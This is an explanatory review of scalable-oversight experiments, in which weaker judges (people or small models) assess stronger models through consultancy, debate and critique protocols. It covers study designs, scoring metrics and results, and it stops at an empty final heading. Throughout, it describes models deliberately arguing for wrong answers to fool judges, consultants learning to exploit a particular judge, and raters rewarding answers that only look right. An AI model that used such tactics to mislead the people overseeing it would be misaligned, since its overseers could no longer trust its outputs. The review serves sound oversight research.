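# Experiments pairing weaker judges or critics with stronger answer models

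## How weak-judge experiments are set up

In a weak-judge experiment, a person or a small language model has to decide whether a more capable model has answered a question correctly. The researcher has the answer key and uses it to score the judge's decisions. Usually the judge gets some help. The stronger model may argue its case, two copies of it may argue against each other, or another model may write a critique. The experiment measures how much better the judge does with the help than without it.

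Researchers pair weak judges with stronger models to study a problem in how companies train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. Developers can also use another language model as the rater. A rater that cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, whether human or model, will reward answers that merely look right. Keeping feedback accurate when the model outperforms its rater is a problem researchers call "scalable oversight". They care most about the case where the model outperforms its supervisor at nearly everything, but that case is hard to test because nobody would know the correct answers. They therefore use tasks on which the model beats a particular judge and somebody still knows the answers.

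The weak judge may stand in for a person or for an older model. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) use small language models in place of human participants because they are cheaper and faster. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer could naturally use its previous model to train the next one. A small model judging a larger one from the same family is already a small-scale version of that arrangement. The small model is only an analogy for a human judge, and Kenton and colleagues (2024) count it as a key uncertainty whether people could follow a superhuman system's arguments at all.

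### Sandwiching

The design goes back to Ajeya Cotra's 2021 blog post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Cotra noted that GPT-3, a large language model of the time, seemed to know more about illness than the average forum user but had no particular tendency to give its best advice. She suggested "sandwiching" such a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable. Researchers would then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the experts' judgments without the experts contributing to the training.

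*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts try to get the model to perform well until they are satisfied with the results, and experts then check whether they were right to be satisfied. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and run the inner loop again. The aim is a method that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, because outside the laboratory no expert will be available to correct them.

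In their own, simpler trial, participants could chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant, but not retrain it. Answer keys from two existing question sets replaced the experts. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, participants averaged 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the assistant, whose best score on its own was 65.6%. On QuALITY, a reading-comprehension set, participants had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. They scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the assistant, which scored 66.9% on its own.

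Those numbers have two important caveats. Participants learned the right answer after every question, which no real supervisor would. The researchers also excluded two of their ten participants for performing too well (one scored 84% on MMLU unaided). A sandwiching experiment needs participants who don't outperform the model, but excluding these two also makes it harder to see cases where the assistant fails to help.

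Many later experiments simplify the sandwiching setup further. Kenton and colleagues (2024) still use an answer key in place of experts, and they use small models in place of non-experts. Other experiments keep human participants. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) compares what non-experts and experts can each get from a model that builds software from plain-language instructions.

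Cotra also asked what happens once a model beats every human at a task. She bet that if the same tools had worked in several domains and for people at several levels of ability, there would be no particular reason for them to stop working when the model became slightly better than the best humans. The size of the gap between judge and model matters for this bet, because if a protocol's benefit shrinks as the gap widens, success in sandwiching experiments is poor evidence that the protocol will work on models that surpass all humans.

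### One question, five protocols

Here is a question with two options. A shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. Is the final price (A) the same as the original price, or (B) 4% lower? The answer is B, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, but A is tempting.

In direct answering, the judge reads the question and the options and picks an answer without a stronger model taking part. If the judge does no better than this under a protocol, the stronger model's help has added nothing.

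In consultancy, a coin toss decides whether the answer model must argue for option A or B, regardless of which it would have chosen. The judge reads the question, the options and the argument, can usually question the model, and then picks an option. Michael and colleagues introduced the format in 2023. The random assignment simulates a bad case of human feedback, in which raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that an ordinary user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge, though the user's answer is not chosen by coin toss.

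In open consultancy, the answer model argues for the answer it would itself give, rather than one assigned by a coin flip. On the price question, that will nearly always be B. The judge reads the same kind of material as before.

The consultancy baseline can change a lot depending on whether the model chooses which side to argue or is assigned one by coin toss. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of the arguments it reads, whether or not they are right. In ordinary consultancy, where a coin toss assigns the side, this judge scores 50%. In open consultancy, where the model chooses its side, the same judge scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% if the model chooses correctly 90% of the time. A debate that brings the judge to 65% therefore beats ordinary consultancy by 15 points and loses to open consultancy by 9. Kenton and colleagues (2024) concede that assigning sides by coin toss probably makes ordinary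 consultancy a weak baseline.

In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) argued for the harder baseline. If a model is trained to be as convincing as possible, and the best argument for the truth convinces the judge more than the best argument for the falsehood, then even a model with bad intentions does better by arguing for the truth. A commenter questioned whether the truth would be more convincing. A non-expert who hears only one side may find an argument that √3 is rational just as plausible as an argument that it is irrational, and may need to compare the two in a debate to tell which is right. Roger was describing a trained consultant whose choice of side would be the final answer. Kenton and colleagues (2024) did not train their consultants. They selected the consultancies in which the coin flip had assigned the model the answer it already favored, and they left the verdict to the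 judge. Roger pointed out this difference in the forum discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

In debate, two copies of the strong model argue for answers A and B. Each reads the question and the transcript so far, then writes an argument. Any reasoning they do beforehand stays private. After a fixed number of rounds, commonly three, the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. In the simultaneous form, neither debater sees the other's argument until the round is over. In the sequential form, the second speaker sees the first speaker's argument before replying and may benefit from it. If the debater for A argues that a 20% increase and a 20% decrease cancel out, the debater for B can reply that the decrease applies to a larger number. The judge then only has to recognise the flaw, not find it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety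 via debate* (2018) in the hope that such exchanges would favour the truth.

Proposer-critic debate drops the two options. The answer model writes its own solution, such as "the price is unchanged". A critic reads the question and the solution, states whether it agrees, and explains why. The judge reads all of this and decides whether the solution is correct. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic is free to agree. Kenton and colleagues (2026) reward the critic when the judge rejects the solution, so agreeing lowers the critic's expected reward.

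Here the judge accepts or rejects a single answer instead of choosing between answers, so the natural baseline is different. It should test whether the judge can assess someone else's solution, whereas direct answering would test whether the judge can solve the problem itself. Elasky and colleagues therefore also run a simplified consultancy in which the judge sees the problem and the proposed answer but no argument.

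### Four ways to make a gap

The oldest device in language-model debates is information asymmetry. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a QuALITY story but keep it from the judge. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) does the same with images, using a "blind" judge. This imitates a supervisor who has not read what the model has read, such as a long report or a large body of code, but not one who is less able than the model. Much of the gap closes if the judge is given the story, whereas a layperson given a hard proof still can't follow it. Hidden text also suits debate unusually well, because the decisive evidence is often a sentence that a debater can quote. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) uses a related device, giving some of its debaters a calculator.

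Using a smaller or older model as the judge creates a skill gap and fairly directly imitates the case where an old model trains a new one. The size of the gap is harder to determine because it depends on the task. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the answer model solves 73.7% of the programming problems and the judge solves 65.2%. In another, on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the answer model solves 62.5% and the judge 12.5%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) relies instead on public leaderboards, which measure ability more broadly but provide little information about the gap on the experiment's own questions.

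A smaller judge often has a similar design and similar training data to the model it judges. The experiments can therefore miss the qualitatively different failures that, Kenton and colleagues (2026) warn, the gap between a person and a superhuman system may involve. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also suspect that ordinary training prepares models much better for answering questions than for judging debates. If so, debate may score badly for reasons unrelated to the gap in capability.

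Researchers can also create a weaker judge by restricting a model's reasoning. Kenton and colleagues (2026) switch off their judge's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and hold its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it is unlikely to solve the mathematics problems by itself. Because the judge is the same model in both conditions, its training and preferences stay the same. The set-up resembles supervision under time pressure, which Bowman and colleagues impose on people with a five-minute limit. However, the restriction leaves the judge's knowledge intact, and a judge that cannot work through a problem may also be unable to work through a critique of it. The restriction also does not reliably weaken every judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that letting their judges reason first made no significant difference or lowered their accuracy.

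Non-expert human judges most closely resemble the supervisor most people have in mind. Carro and colleagues collected 507 human decisions on questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Because people bring prior beliefs, each participant gave an answer and a confidence rating before reading the debate and served as their own baseline. Such studies are expensive, so they stay small, and individuals differ a great deal, as Bowman and colleagues' two outliers showed. The knowledge gap may also be smaller than it looks. One of Carro and colleagues' topics is whether supersonic airliners ever flew commercially, which a layperson with a search engine could settle in a minute. In such cases the judge lacks access to information, somewhat as in experiments that hide a text from the judge.

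### Scoring the judge

Raw accuracy is hard to compare across tasks, so some papers report the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (protocol − low baseline) / (high reference − low baseline)

Suppose a judge scores 60% when answering directly and 66% after a debate, and the strong model scores 80% on its own. Debate has recovered 6 of the 20 available points, or 30%. If the low baseline is instead the judge's score after consultancy, at 54%, the same 66% means debate has recovered 12 of 26 points, or 46%.

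A small gain can also look large as a percentage of a narrow gap, so the percentage means little without the three accuracies used to calculate it. In the training study by Kenton and colleagues (2026), the answer model reached 72.63% accuracy when a weak judge rewarded it without debate, 74.74% with debate, and 77.30% when it trained on the true answers. Debate therefore closed 2.11 points of a 4.67-point gap, or about 45%. If training on the true answers had scored 20 points above the no-debate result, the same 2.11 points would have been about 11% of the gap.

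Accuracy has another weakness when the judge accepts or rejects a single answer. Strong models are often right, so a judge that approves everything will often be right too. Macro-F1 corrects for this. For the verdict "incorrect", count the hits (wrong answers that the judge rejected), the false alarms (right answers that it rejected) and the misses (wrong answers that it accepted). The F1 score is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). Do the same for the verdict "correct" and average the two scores. Here are two invented judges marking 100 answers, of which 80 are right:

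| | Always accepts | Actually checks |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 80 | 64 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 0 | 14 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| F1 for "correct" | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| F1 for "incorrect" | 0 | 0.56 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

A judge that always agrees can beat a more discerning judge on accuracy when most answers are right. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1 because the share of right answers varies between their tasks, and because consultancy especially inclines judges to agree with the consultant. The problem is milder when a coin toss decides whether the consultant argues for the right or the wrong answer, since a judge that always agrees is then right 50% of the time.

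### Telling a gap effect from a task effect

Suppose a researcher tests debate on programming problems with two models close in ability, and on logic puzzles with two models far apart. Debate adds 2 points over direct answering in the programming test and 12 in the puzzle test. It is tempting to conclude that debate helps more when the gap is wide. But the models and the task changed together, and only the missing combinations can show which of them mattered. The remedy is to change one of the models while the task stays fixed, and then to change the task while the pair stays fixed. Say the researcher does so and gets this (invented) table of gains, in percentage points:

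| | Programming problems | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow-gap pair | +2 | +11 |
| Wide-gap pair | +3 | +12 |

In the table, widening the gap adds 1 point, while switching from programs to logic puzzles adds 9, so the "gap effect" was almost entirely a task effect. Perhaps a flaw in a logic puzzle is easier to check than a bug in a program once somebody has pointed it out. If the table had instead shown 12 in the bottom right corner and 2 everywhere else, debate would have needed both the wide gap and the puzzles to have a large effect.

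The same judge and answer model can be close in ability on one task and far apart on another, so researchers have to measure the gap for each task. Switching to a stronger answer model widens the gap, but the stronger model also makes fewer mistakes for the judge to catch and may give more persuasive arguments for the ones it does make.

Elasky and colleagues test three pairs of models on programming problems and two on puzzles, with no pair tested on both. The gaps in solve rate are about 9 to 13 points for the programming pairs and about 32 and 50 points for the puzzle pairs. They acknowledge that the puzzles are much harder than the programming problems and that their pairings do not cleanly separate the critic's advantage over the judge from broader differences in capability. Kenton and colleagues (2024) come closer to covering every combination of models and tasks. They run the same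 four judges on eight text tasks (a ninth task includes images, which only one of the judges can read), and they use GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, both on its own and with an explanatory article that only the debaters can read.

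## Reading-comprehension debates with the text hidden from the judge

Much of the early evidence that debate helps a weak judge comes from one kind of task. Two debaters read a short story, and a judge who has not read it must answer a question about it from what they choose to reveal. In the best-known result, from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), model judges scored 48% without help and 76% after a debate, while human judges scored 60% and 88%. Later researchers tested whether debate would still help when the baseline was tougher, the judge was weaker or no text was hidden.

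The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts several thousand words long. The question writers read the whole text. Other people then answered the questions, some with unlimited time and some after skimming the text for 45 seconds. The debate experiments mostly use questions that the readers with unlimited time got right and most of the skimmers got wrong. Researchers usually keep two of the four options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a random guess is right half the time. They also favour old science fiction, because a judge is unlikely to know the plot.

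*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives a typical example, in which two debaters disagree about whether a family is travelling through space as missionaries who want to colonise new planets or to make money. One debater quotes a character who plans to build a community and have lots of babies. The other quotes the grandfather, who boasts of having made a hundred million dollars. Neither quotation settles the question, and the judge can't read the rest of the story.

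### Debates between people

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested debate on QuALITY in two 2022 studies, with people writing and judging the arguments. Neither one-round nor two-round debates made the judges more accurate. The judges could briefly read the story, so they didn't depend entirely on the debaters.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story completely from the judge. They recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debate team, as both debaters and judges. In each round a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software verified. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04).

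When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Human judges scored 78% after GPT-4 debates and 80% after GPT-4 consultancies. GPT-4 quoted only about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and it often repeated itself. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Debate's failure to beat consultancy here therefore partly reflects GPT-4's weakness as a deceptive consultant. The comparison between people and GPT-4 is also slightly imperfect, because Michael and colleagues added consultancy and the GPT-4 debaters partway through the study and the mix of participants changed over time.

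### Debates between models

Khan and colleagues got much better debates from language models. Their main debater was GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and they also tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Each debate lasted three rounds, with both debaters writing simultaneously. The researchers prompted them to set out their case in the first round, attack the opponent's case in the second and defend their own in the third. Debaters had 150 words per round and consultants had 300, which capped transcripts at 900 words under both protocols. Model judges tend to favour an answer for its position on the page, so they judged every transcript twice, with the answers swapped the second time.

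The debaters put their quotations between tags, and a program checked whether each one appeared word for word in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labelled matches "verified" and all other quotations "unverified". A judge who hasn't read the story has no other way to tell a real quotation from an invented one. At first, though, model judges believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones, until Khan and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions.

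Two reference scores show how much room there was for improvement. One comes from a "naive" judge that saw only the question and the two answers, which is the same as direct answering, and the other from an "expert" judge that read the whole story.

| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Whole story | 92.5% | 89% or more |

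For the model judge, debate recovered about 62% of the gap between the naive and expert scores, and consultancy about 13%. The human scores are harder to interpret because they come from different sets of questions. The consultancy and debate scores come from 47 questions, on which 21 trained judges gave 953 verdicts. The naive score of 60% comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, and the expert score of 89% comes from the original QuALITY annotators. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly, so they expected people who had read the story to score above 89% on them. Debate recovered 97% of the human gap if the true expert score is 89%, and 70% if it is 100%. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable because both used the same questions, and a larger run with model judges on 400 questions gave the same ranking.

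### A judge that believed the consultant

The 22-point lead of debate over consultancy with a model judge is more than twice the lead with human judges. One reason is that the model judge nearly always agreed with the consultant. Julian Michael put the rate of agreement at about 90% in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, and Arnesen and colleagues report a rate above 90% for the most persuasive consultants.

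A judge that agrees with the consultant 90% of the time can't do well at consultancy, however capable it is. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so the judge must accept at least 80% of the arguments for wrong answers, even if it accepts every argument for a right one. Its accuracy is then at most (100% + 20%) / 2 = 60%. For any agreement rate above 50%, the ceiling is 150% minus that rate. Debate has no such ceiling, because a judge that finds both debaters convincing still has to pick one.

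Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained a less gullible judge by fine-tuning GPT-4-Turbo on about 1,600 debate and consultancy transcripts, using the verdicts and confidence levels that human judges had given in the two earlier experiments. Before training, the model agreed with their consultant 72% of the time. Afterwards it agreed with their most persuasive consultant about half the time, which is how often the consultant was right. Its stated confidence also matched its accuracy much better.

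They then added two tougher versions of consultancy. In "ensembled consultancy", the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the results. If the judge gives A an 80% chance after reading the case for A and a 30% chance after reading the case for B, A's average is 55%. Averaging largely cancels out any tendency the judge has to agree with whichever consultant they are reading. In "double consultancy", the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

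| Protocol | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary consultancy | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

With the new judge, debate led ordinary consultancy by 9 points instead of 22. The two experiments also used different debaters, so the judge's gullibility may not explain the whole difference. But 9 points is close to the 10-point lead with human judges in both earlier studies, which suggests that the 22-point lead exaggerated the benefit of debate.

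Debate's 9-point advantage shrinks to 2 points when it is compared with double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each side. The remaining 2 points reflect everything else about debate, including the chance to reply and training against an opponent. They came almost entirely from harder questions, where the debating model itself would have picked the wrong side. On those questions, judges scored 65.7% after debate and 62.0% after double consultancy, compared with 82.5% and 82.2% on the others.

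All of these baselines assign the consultant a side. Open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, would have been a much harder baseline to beat, because the model judge that read the story was right 92.5% of the time. If the consultant chose correctly that often, a judge who accepted 90% of its arguments regardless of their merits would score about 84%, against 76% for debate. This calculation assumes the consultant is honest, and debate is meant for cases where nobody can rely on that honesty.

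### When debaters get better at winning

Developers who train models to win debates need winning to go along with telling the truth. Khan and colleagues tested this without any training, by making debaters more persuasive when they wrote their arguments. Under best-of-N, the debater wrote up to 32 versions of each argument. A second model, which hadn't read the story, compared each version with a dummy reply claiming only that the other answer was better. The debater used the version that made the second model most confident in the debater's answer. Some debaters also revised their arguments after reading a critique, but this worked less well than best-of-N for the same number of model calls.

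Twenty debaters of varying strength then played a tournament. Each pair argued both sides of every question, and the results gave each debater an Elo rating, the system used in chess. The expected win rate of debater 1 against debater 2 is

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) / 400))

where E₁ and E₂ are their ratings. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 versions per argument rated 141 points above plain Claude 2.1, so the formula predicts that it would win about 69% of their debates. The rating depends only on whom the judge believes, so nobody needs to know the right answers to calculate it.

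When Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate with the higher-rated debaters. Debaters also had an advantage when they argued for the right answer, and better debaters had a larger one. In consultancy, however, as consultants became more persuasive, they gained more when they were wrong than when they were right, and the judge's accuracy fell.

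This is encouraging for debate, but the higher-rated debaters had advantages beyond rhetoric. The underlying model was the best predictor of a debater's rating, and a better model presumably also understands the story better and finds better passages to quote. The stronger debaters did use more and longer verified quotations. The ratings also predicted the accuracy of model judges better than that of human judges. Human judges were less accurate with debates by two weaker models than with debates by GPT-4-Turbo, as expected, but they were about equally accurate with both weaker models, even though the two models' ratings were 139 points apart.

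In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan (2023) used reinforcement learning to make Claude 2 a more convincing debater on hidden QuALITY texts, and trained the judge on the right answers at the same time. Each side wrote one argument without seeing the other's. Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% but did not depend strongly on the debaters' Elo ratings, so the improvement may have come mainly from training the judge. A judge that saw only the question and the answers scored about 67%, much higher than Khan and colleagues' baseline, perhaps because Radhakrishnan drew his questions at random from QuALITY instead of filtering them as strictly as Khan and colleagues did. Arguments therefore added only 6 points before training and 11 after it, although the final accuracy was slightly above the 76% that Khan and colleagues reported.

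Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed and trained only the debater, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. At a given point in a debate, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers played both versions through to the end and recorded the judge's confidence in that side, c₁ and c₂. They then trained the model to prefer the first speech with probability

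P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(c₁ − c₂)))

With confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, P is about 80%. The standard method would record only that the first speech did better, not by how much.

After training, the model won 82.5% of its debates against the version it had started from, and judge accuracy was 4 points higher. The debater's reward did not use the correct answers. Training consultants in the same way also made them more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate. Training led debaters to quote almost twice as much of the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated nearly all of their quotations in the second speech. An untrained GPT-4o judge largely agreed with the original judge about which debaters were the most convincing (a correlation of 0.98) but agreed much less about the consultants (0.51), apparently because the consultants had learned what worked on the original judge.

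The four-point gain is modest and comes from a small model on a single task. Several of the 2026 studies train larger models against weaker judges on problems with no hidden text.

### Weaker judges gained less

Khan and colleagues also had four models judge the same GPT-4-Turbo debates: GPT-4-Turbo itself, Claude 2.1, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral. Any difference in the results therefore had to come from the judge.

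Debate helped more capable judges more. It recovered about 60% of the gap between the naive and expert scores, and its lead over the other protocols grew with the judge's ability. Consultancy recovered a smaller share of the gap as judges improved, because the baselines rose while its accuracy barely increased. Stronger judges were also better at telling good arguments from bad ones at every level of debater skill.

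Debate therefore worked best without a capability gap, when GPT-4-Turbo judged copies of itself that had read the story. Widening the gap by weakening the judge reduced the benefit. This suggests debate may work poorly across a wide gap, but the weaker judges had faults besides knowing less than the debaters. GPT-3.5-Turbo often changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, and its accuracy fell when debates ran beyond two rounds. These faults would hurt its judging no matter who was debating. The experiment by Arnesen and colleagues is even further from testing a weak judge with strong debaters, since its debaters were far smaller than the GPT-4-Turbo judge, which was the stronger model in most respects.

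Letting the judge ask questions didn't help either. Human judges were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters after each round or read a finished transcript. Model judges did worse when GPT-4-Turbo asked the debaters questions. Khan and colleagues found the human result surprising, because questions should let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. Perhaps a judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know what to ask for, and the debaters already have every reason to quote their best passage. In consultancy, however, accuracy rose with more rounds of questions. There the judge has no opposing debater to bring up missing evidence and must try to get it from the consultant.

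### How much of the gain was evidence?

A judge that hasn't read the story needs both the relevant passages and an explanation of what they show. If debate helps mainly by supplying the passages, these experiments provide little evidence about whether it helps a judge that already has the material but can't follow it.

Khan and colleagues separated the effects of quotations and arguments by running the protocols with quotations alone, arguments alone, and both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments lowered its accuracy because they helped the wrong side more than the right one. It was least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments because they considered them a more natural format for human readers.

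The human judges' mistakes also suggest that their verdicts depended on the evidence they were shown. In 67% of the debates they got wrong, the debater arguing for the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, often overlooking a passage that would have settled the question. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges, 13 of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on the quotations.

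Rebuttal, by contrast, seems to have mattered little. Arnesen and colleagues trained a separate model for one-round debates, in which neither side can reply to the other, and the judge was just as accurate as with two rounds. Khan and colleagues' model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. These results are hard to reconcile with the original case for debate, which rests on the idea that an opponent can expose a lie. But these debaters may have been bad at exposing lies. In 26% of the debates that the human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had failed to respond properly to its opponent.

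In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges were 10 points more accurate after human debates than after human consultancies, even though the debates revealed less of the story on average (3.5% versus 5.8%). A consultant with the wrong answer can quote at length and leave out the one passage that matters, but an opponent in a debate has a reason to quote it. Debate in these experiments mainly supplies evidence selected by both sides. Double consultancy also does this, without any exchange between the sides, and its accuracy is within 2 points of debate's. A useful further comparison would be a model that has no side to defend and picks out the most relevant passages for the judge.

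This affects how far the results carry over. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still uses hidden QuALITY texts, on the grounds that a judge without the story must rely on the quality of the arguments, which makes the outcome more sensitive to reasoning skill. In the quotation experiment, however, the judge did better without the arguments, which suggests otherwise. Carro and colleagues report the objection that verified quotations and privileged access to the text limit how well such experiments can test the advantages that theory predicts for debate. Elasky and colleagues avoid this problem because their judge checks a visible answer instead of recovering a hidden text.

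Khan and colleagues had tried debate without hidden text before settling on QuALITY. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate did worse than ordinary prompting on nine of ten question sets, all except TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. They then gave the less capable Claude 2 debates between copies of GPT-4 to judge, but on questions such as those in MMLU, Claude 2 did no better with the debates than alone. Khan and colleagues suspected that it was too poor at weighing arguments to benefit. Another problem was that on many of these questions, a debater assigned the wrong answer couldn't make a plausible case for it and often conceded, whereas a long story nearly always contains something to quote for either side. These were preliminary tests with 2023 models, and the researchers recommended trying again with the next generation. Kenton and colleagues (2024) did so on nine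 tasks, most of them without a hidden text.

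## Weaker judges across nine tasks, most without hidden text

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) ran the first broad test of debate on tasks where the judge can see everything the debaters see. In the main experiments, one strong model, Gemini Pro 1.5, played every debater, and four models of different strength judged the debates on nine tasks. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate usually helped, as it had for Khan and colleagues. When nothing was hidden, two of the four judges did worse after a debate than when they answered alone, and only one did significantly better.

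### Nine tasks and four judges

Each task supplies 128 questions with two possible answers, one right and one wrong.

| Task | Questions | Hidden from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Long stories, mostly science fiction | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
| GPQA-extractive | Very hard science questions | An expert's explanation of the answer |
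| GPQA | Questions from the same science set | Nothing |
| MMLU | School and college exams in many subjects | Nothing |
| GSM8KQA | Grade-school mathematics | Nothing |
| PrOntoQA | Logic problems built from invented facts | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite popular misconceptions | Nothing |
| MMMU | College-level questions with pictures | Nothing |

Kenton and colleagues call the first three tasks "extractive", the next five "closed" and the last one "multimodal".

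One BoolQ question is whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. In the published debate, both debaters quote the same statement from the Wikipedia article, that the cystic duct joins another duct to form the common bile duct. One concludes that the cystic duct is part of the common bile duct and therefore the same thing. The other replies that two ducts that merge into a third are separate from it. A language model may know the answer without seeing the article, so hiding a Wikipedia page handicaps the judge less than hiding an obscure story.

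The closed tasks require the judge to check reasoning. A GSM8KQA problem might be to find how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The two options are short computer programs. To make these options, the researchers had Gemini Pro 1.0 write 32 programs for each problem, ran them all, and kept one that produced the right number and one that didn't. In PrOntoQA the options are two chains of logical steps, and the wrong one swaps "is" and "is not".

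For most of the multiple-choice sets, the researchers paired the right answer with a random wrong one. For QuALITY, they used questions that Khan and colleagues had already filtered for tempting wrong answers. A random wrong answer is presumably easier to dismiss, which would raise the judge's unaided score and leave debate less room to improve on it.

The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Gemma 7B judged worst, GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 were roughly level, and Pro 1.5 judged best. Since Pro 1.5 was always the debater, the capability gap was widest with Gemma 7B and disappeared when Pro 1.5 judged copies of itself. Only Pro 1.5 could read images, so the task with pictures had no capability gap and provides little evidence about weak judges.

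Debates ran for three rounds. In each round, both debaters argued simultaneously, with 150 words per turn. For each turn, the debater wrote four versions of its argument and Pro 1.5 picked the most persuasive. In consultancy, the judge asked a question after each of the consultant's turns except the last. Judges gave their verdicts without writing out reasoning first.

### Debate against direct answering

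The table shows how each judge did with debate compared with answering directly, without the article.

| Judge | Extractive tasks | Closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The p-values come from a permutation test. For each question, a program randomly swaps the judge's result under debate with its result under direct answering, then recalculates the difference in accuracy across all questions. It repeats this 10,000 times. For GPT-3.5, about 3.7% of these shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one.

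GPT-3.5's p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence because it is the best of four results. A common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 1.25% here, and GPT-3.5 doesn't meet it. There is also little reason to think that debate works for GPT-3.5 but fails for Pro 1.0, since the two models are about equally good judges and their p-values, 0.037 and 0.1, are compatible with the same small benefit. Kenton and colleagues regard these two judges as the most informative about supervising a stronger model and describe the benefit of debate as small or absent.

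Pro 1.5 gives the clearest sign of a task effect. It was both judge and debater on every task, so the capability gap can't explain why debate helped on the extractive tasks and hurt on the closed ones. Pro 1.5 answers about 84% of the closed questions correctly on its own. On these questions, the debaters have no information that the judge lacks, and one of them argues as persuasively as it can for the wrong answer.

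The effect of the gap is less clear. On the closed tasks, debate hurt the judge with the widest gap and the judge with no gap, while the two in between gained slightly if at all. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the transcripts. It did have trouble with long inputs, and when the researchers added six worked examples to its prompt, it failed to give usable verdicts on debates in three of the tasks. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal also found that debate helped only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. So debate may be useless when the gap is very wide because the judge can't follow it, even though that judge has the most to learn.

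On the extractive tasks, every judge did best when it read the article itself. Even Gemma 7B did better with the text than with a debate about it between two much stronger models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to debate on GPQA-extractive, where the "article" is an expert's explanation of the correct answer. Still, the results favor having supervisors read the source when they can.

Kenton and colleagues write that if the evidence for debate had been strong, debate would have clearly beaten direct answering, and on the extractive tasks it might even have matched a judge who had read the article. They say they found neither.

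On the task with pictures, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

### Judges that missed the point

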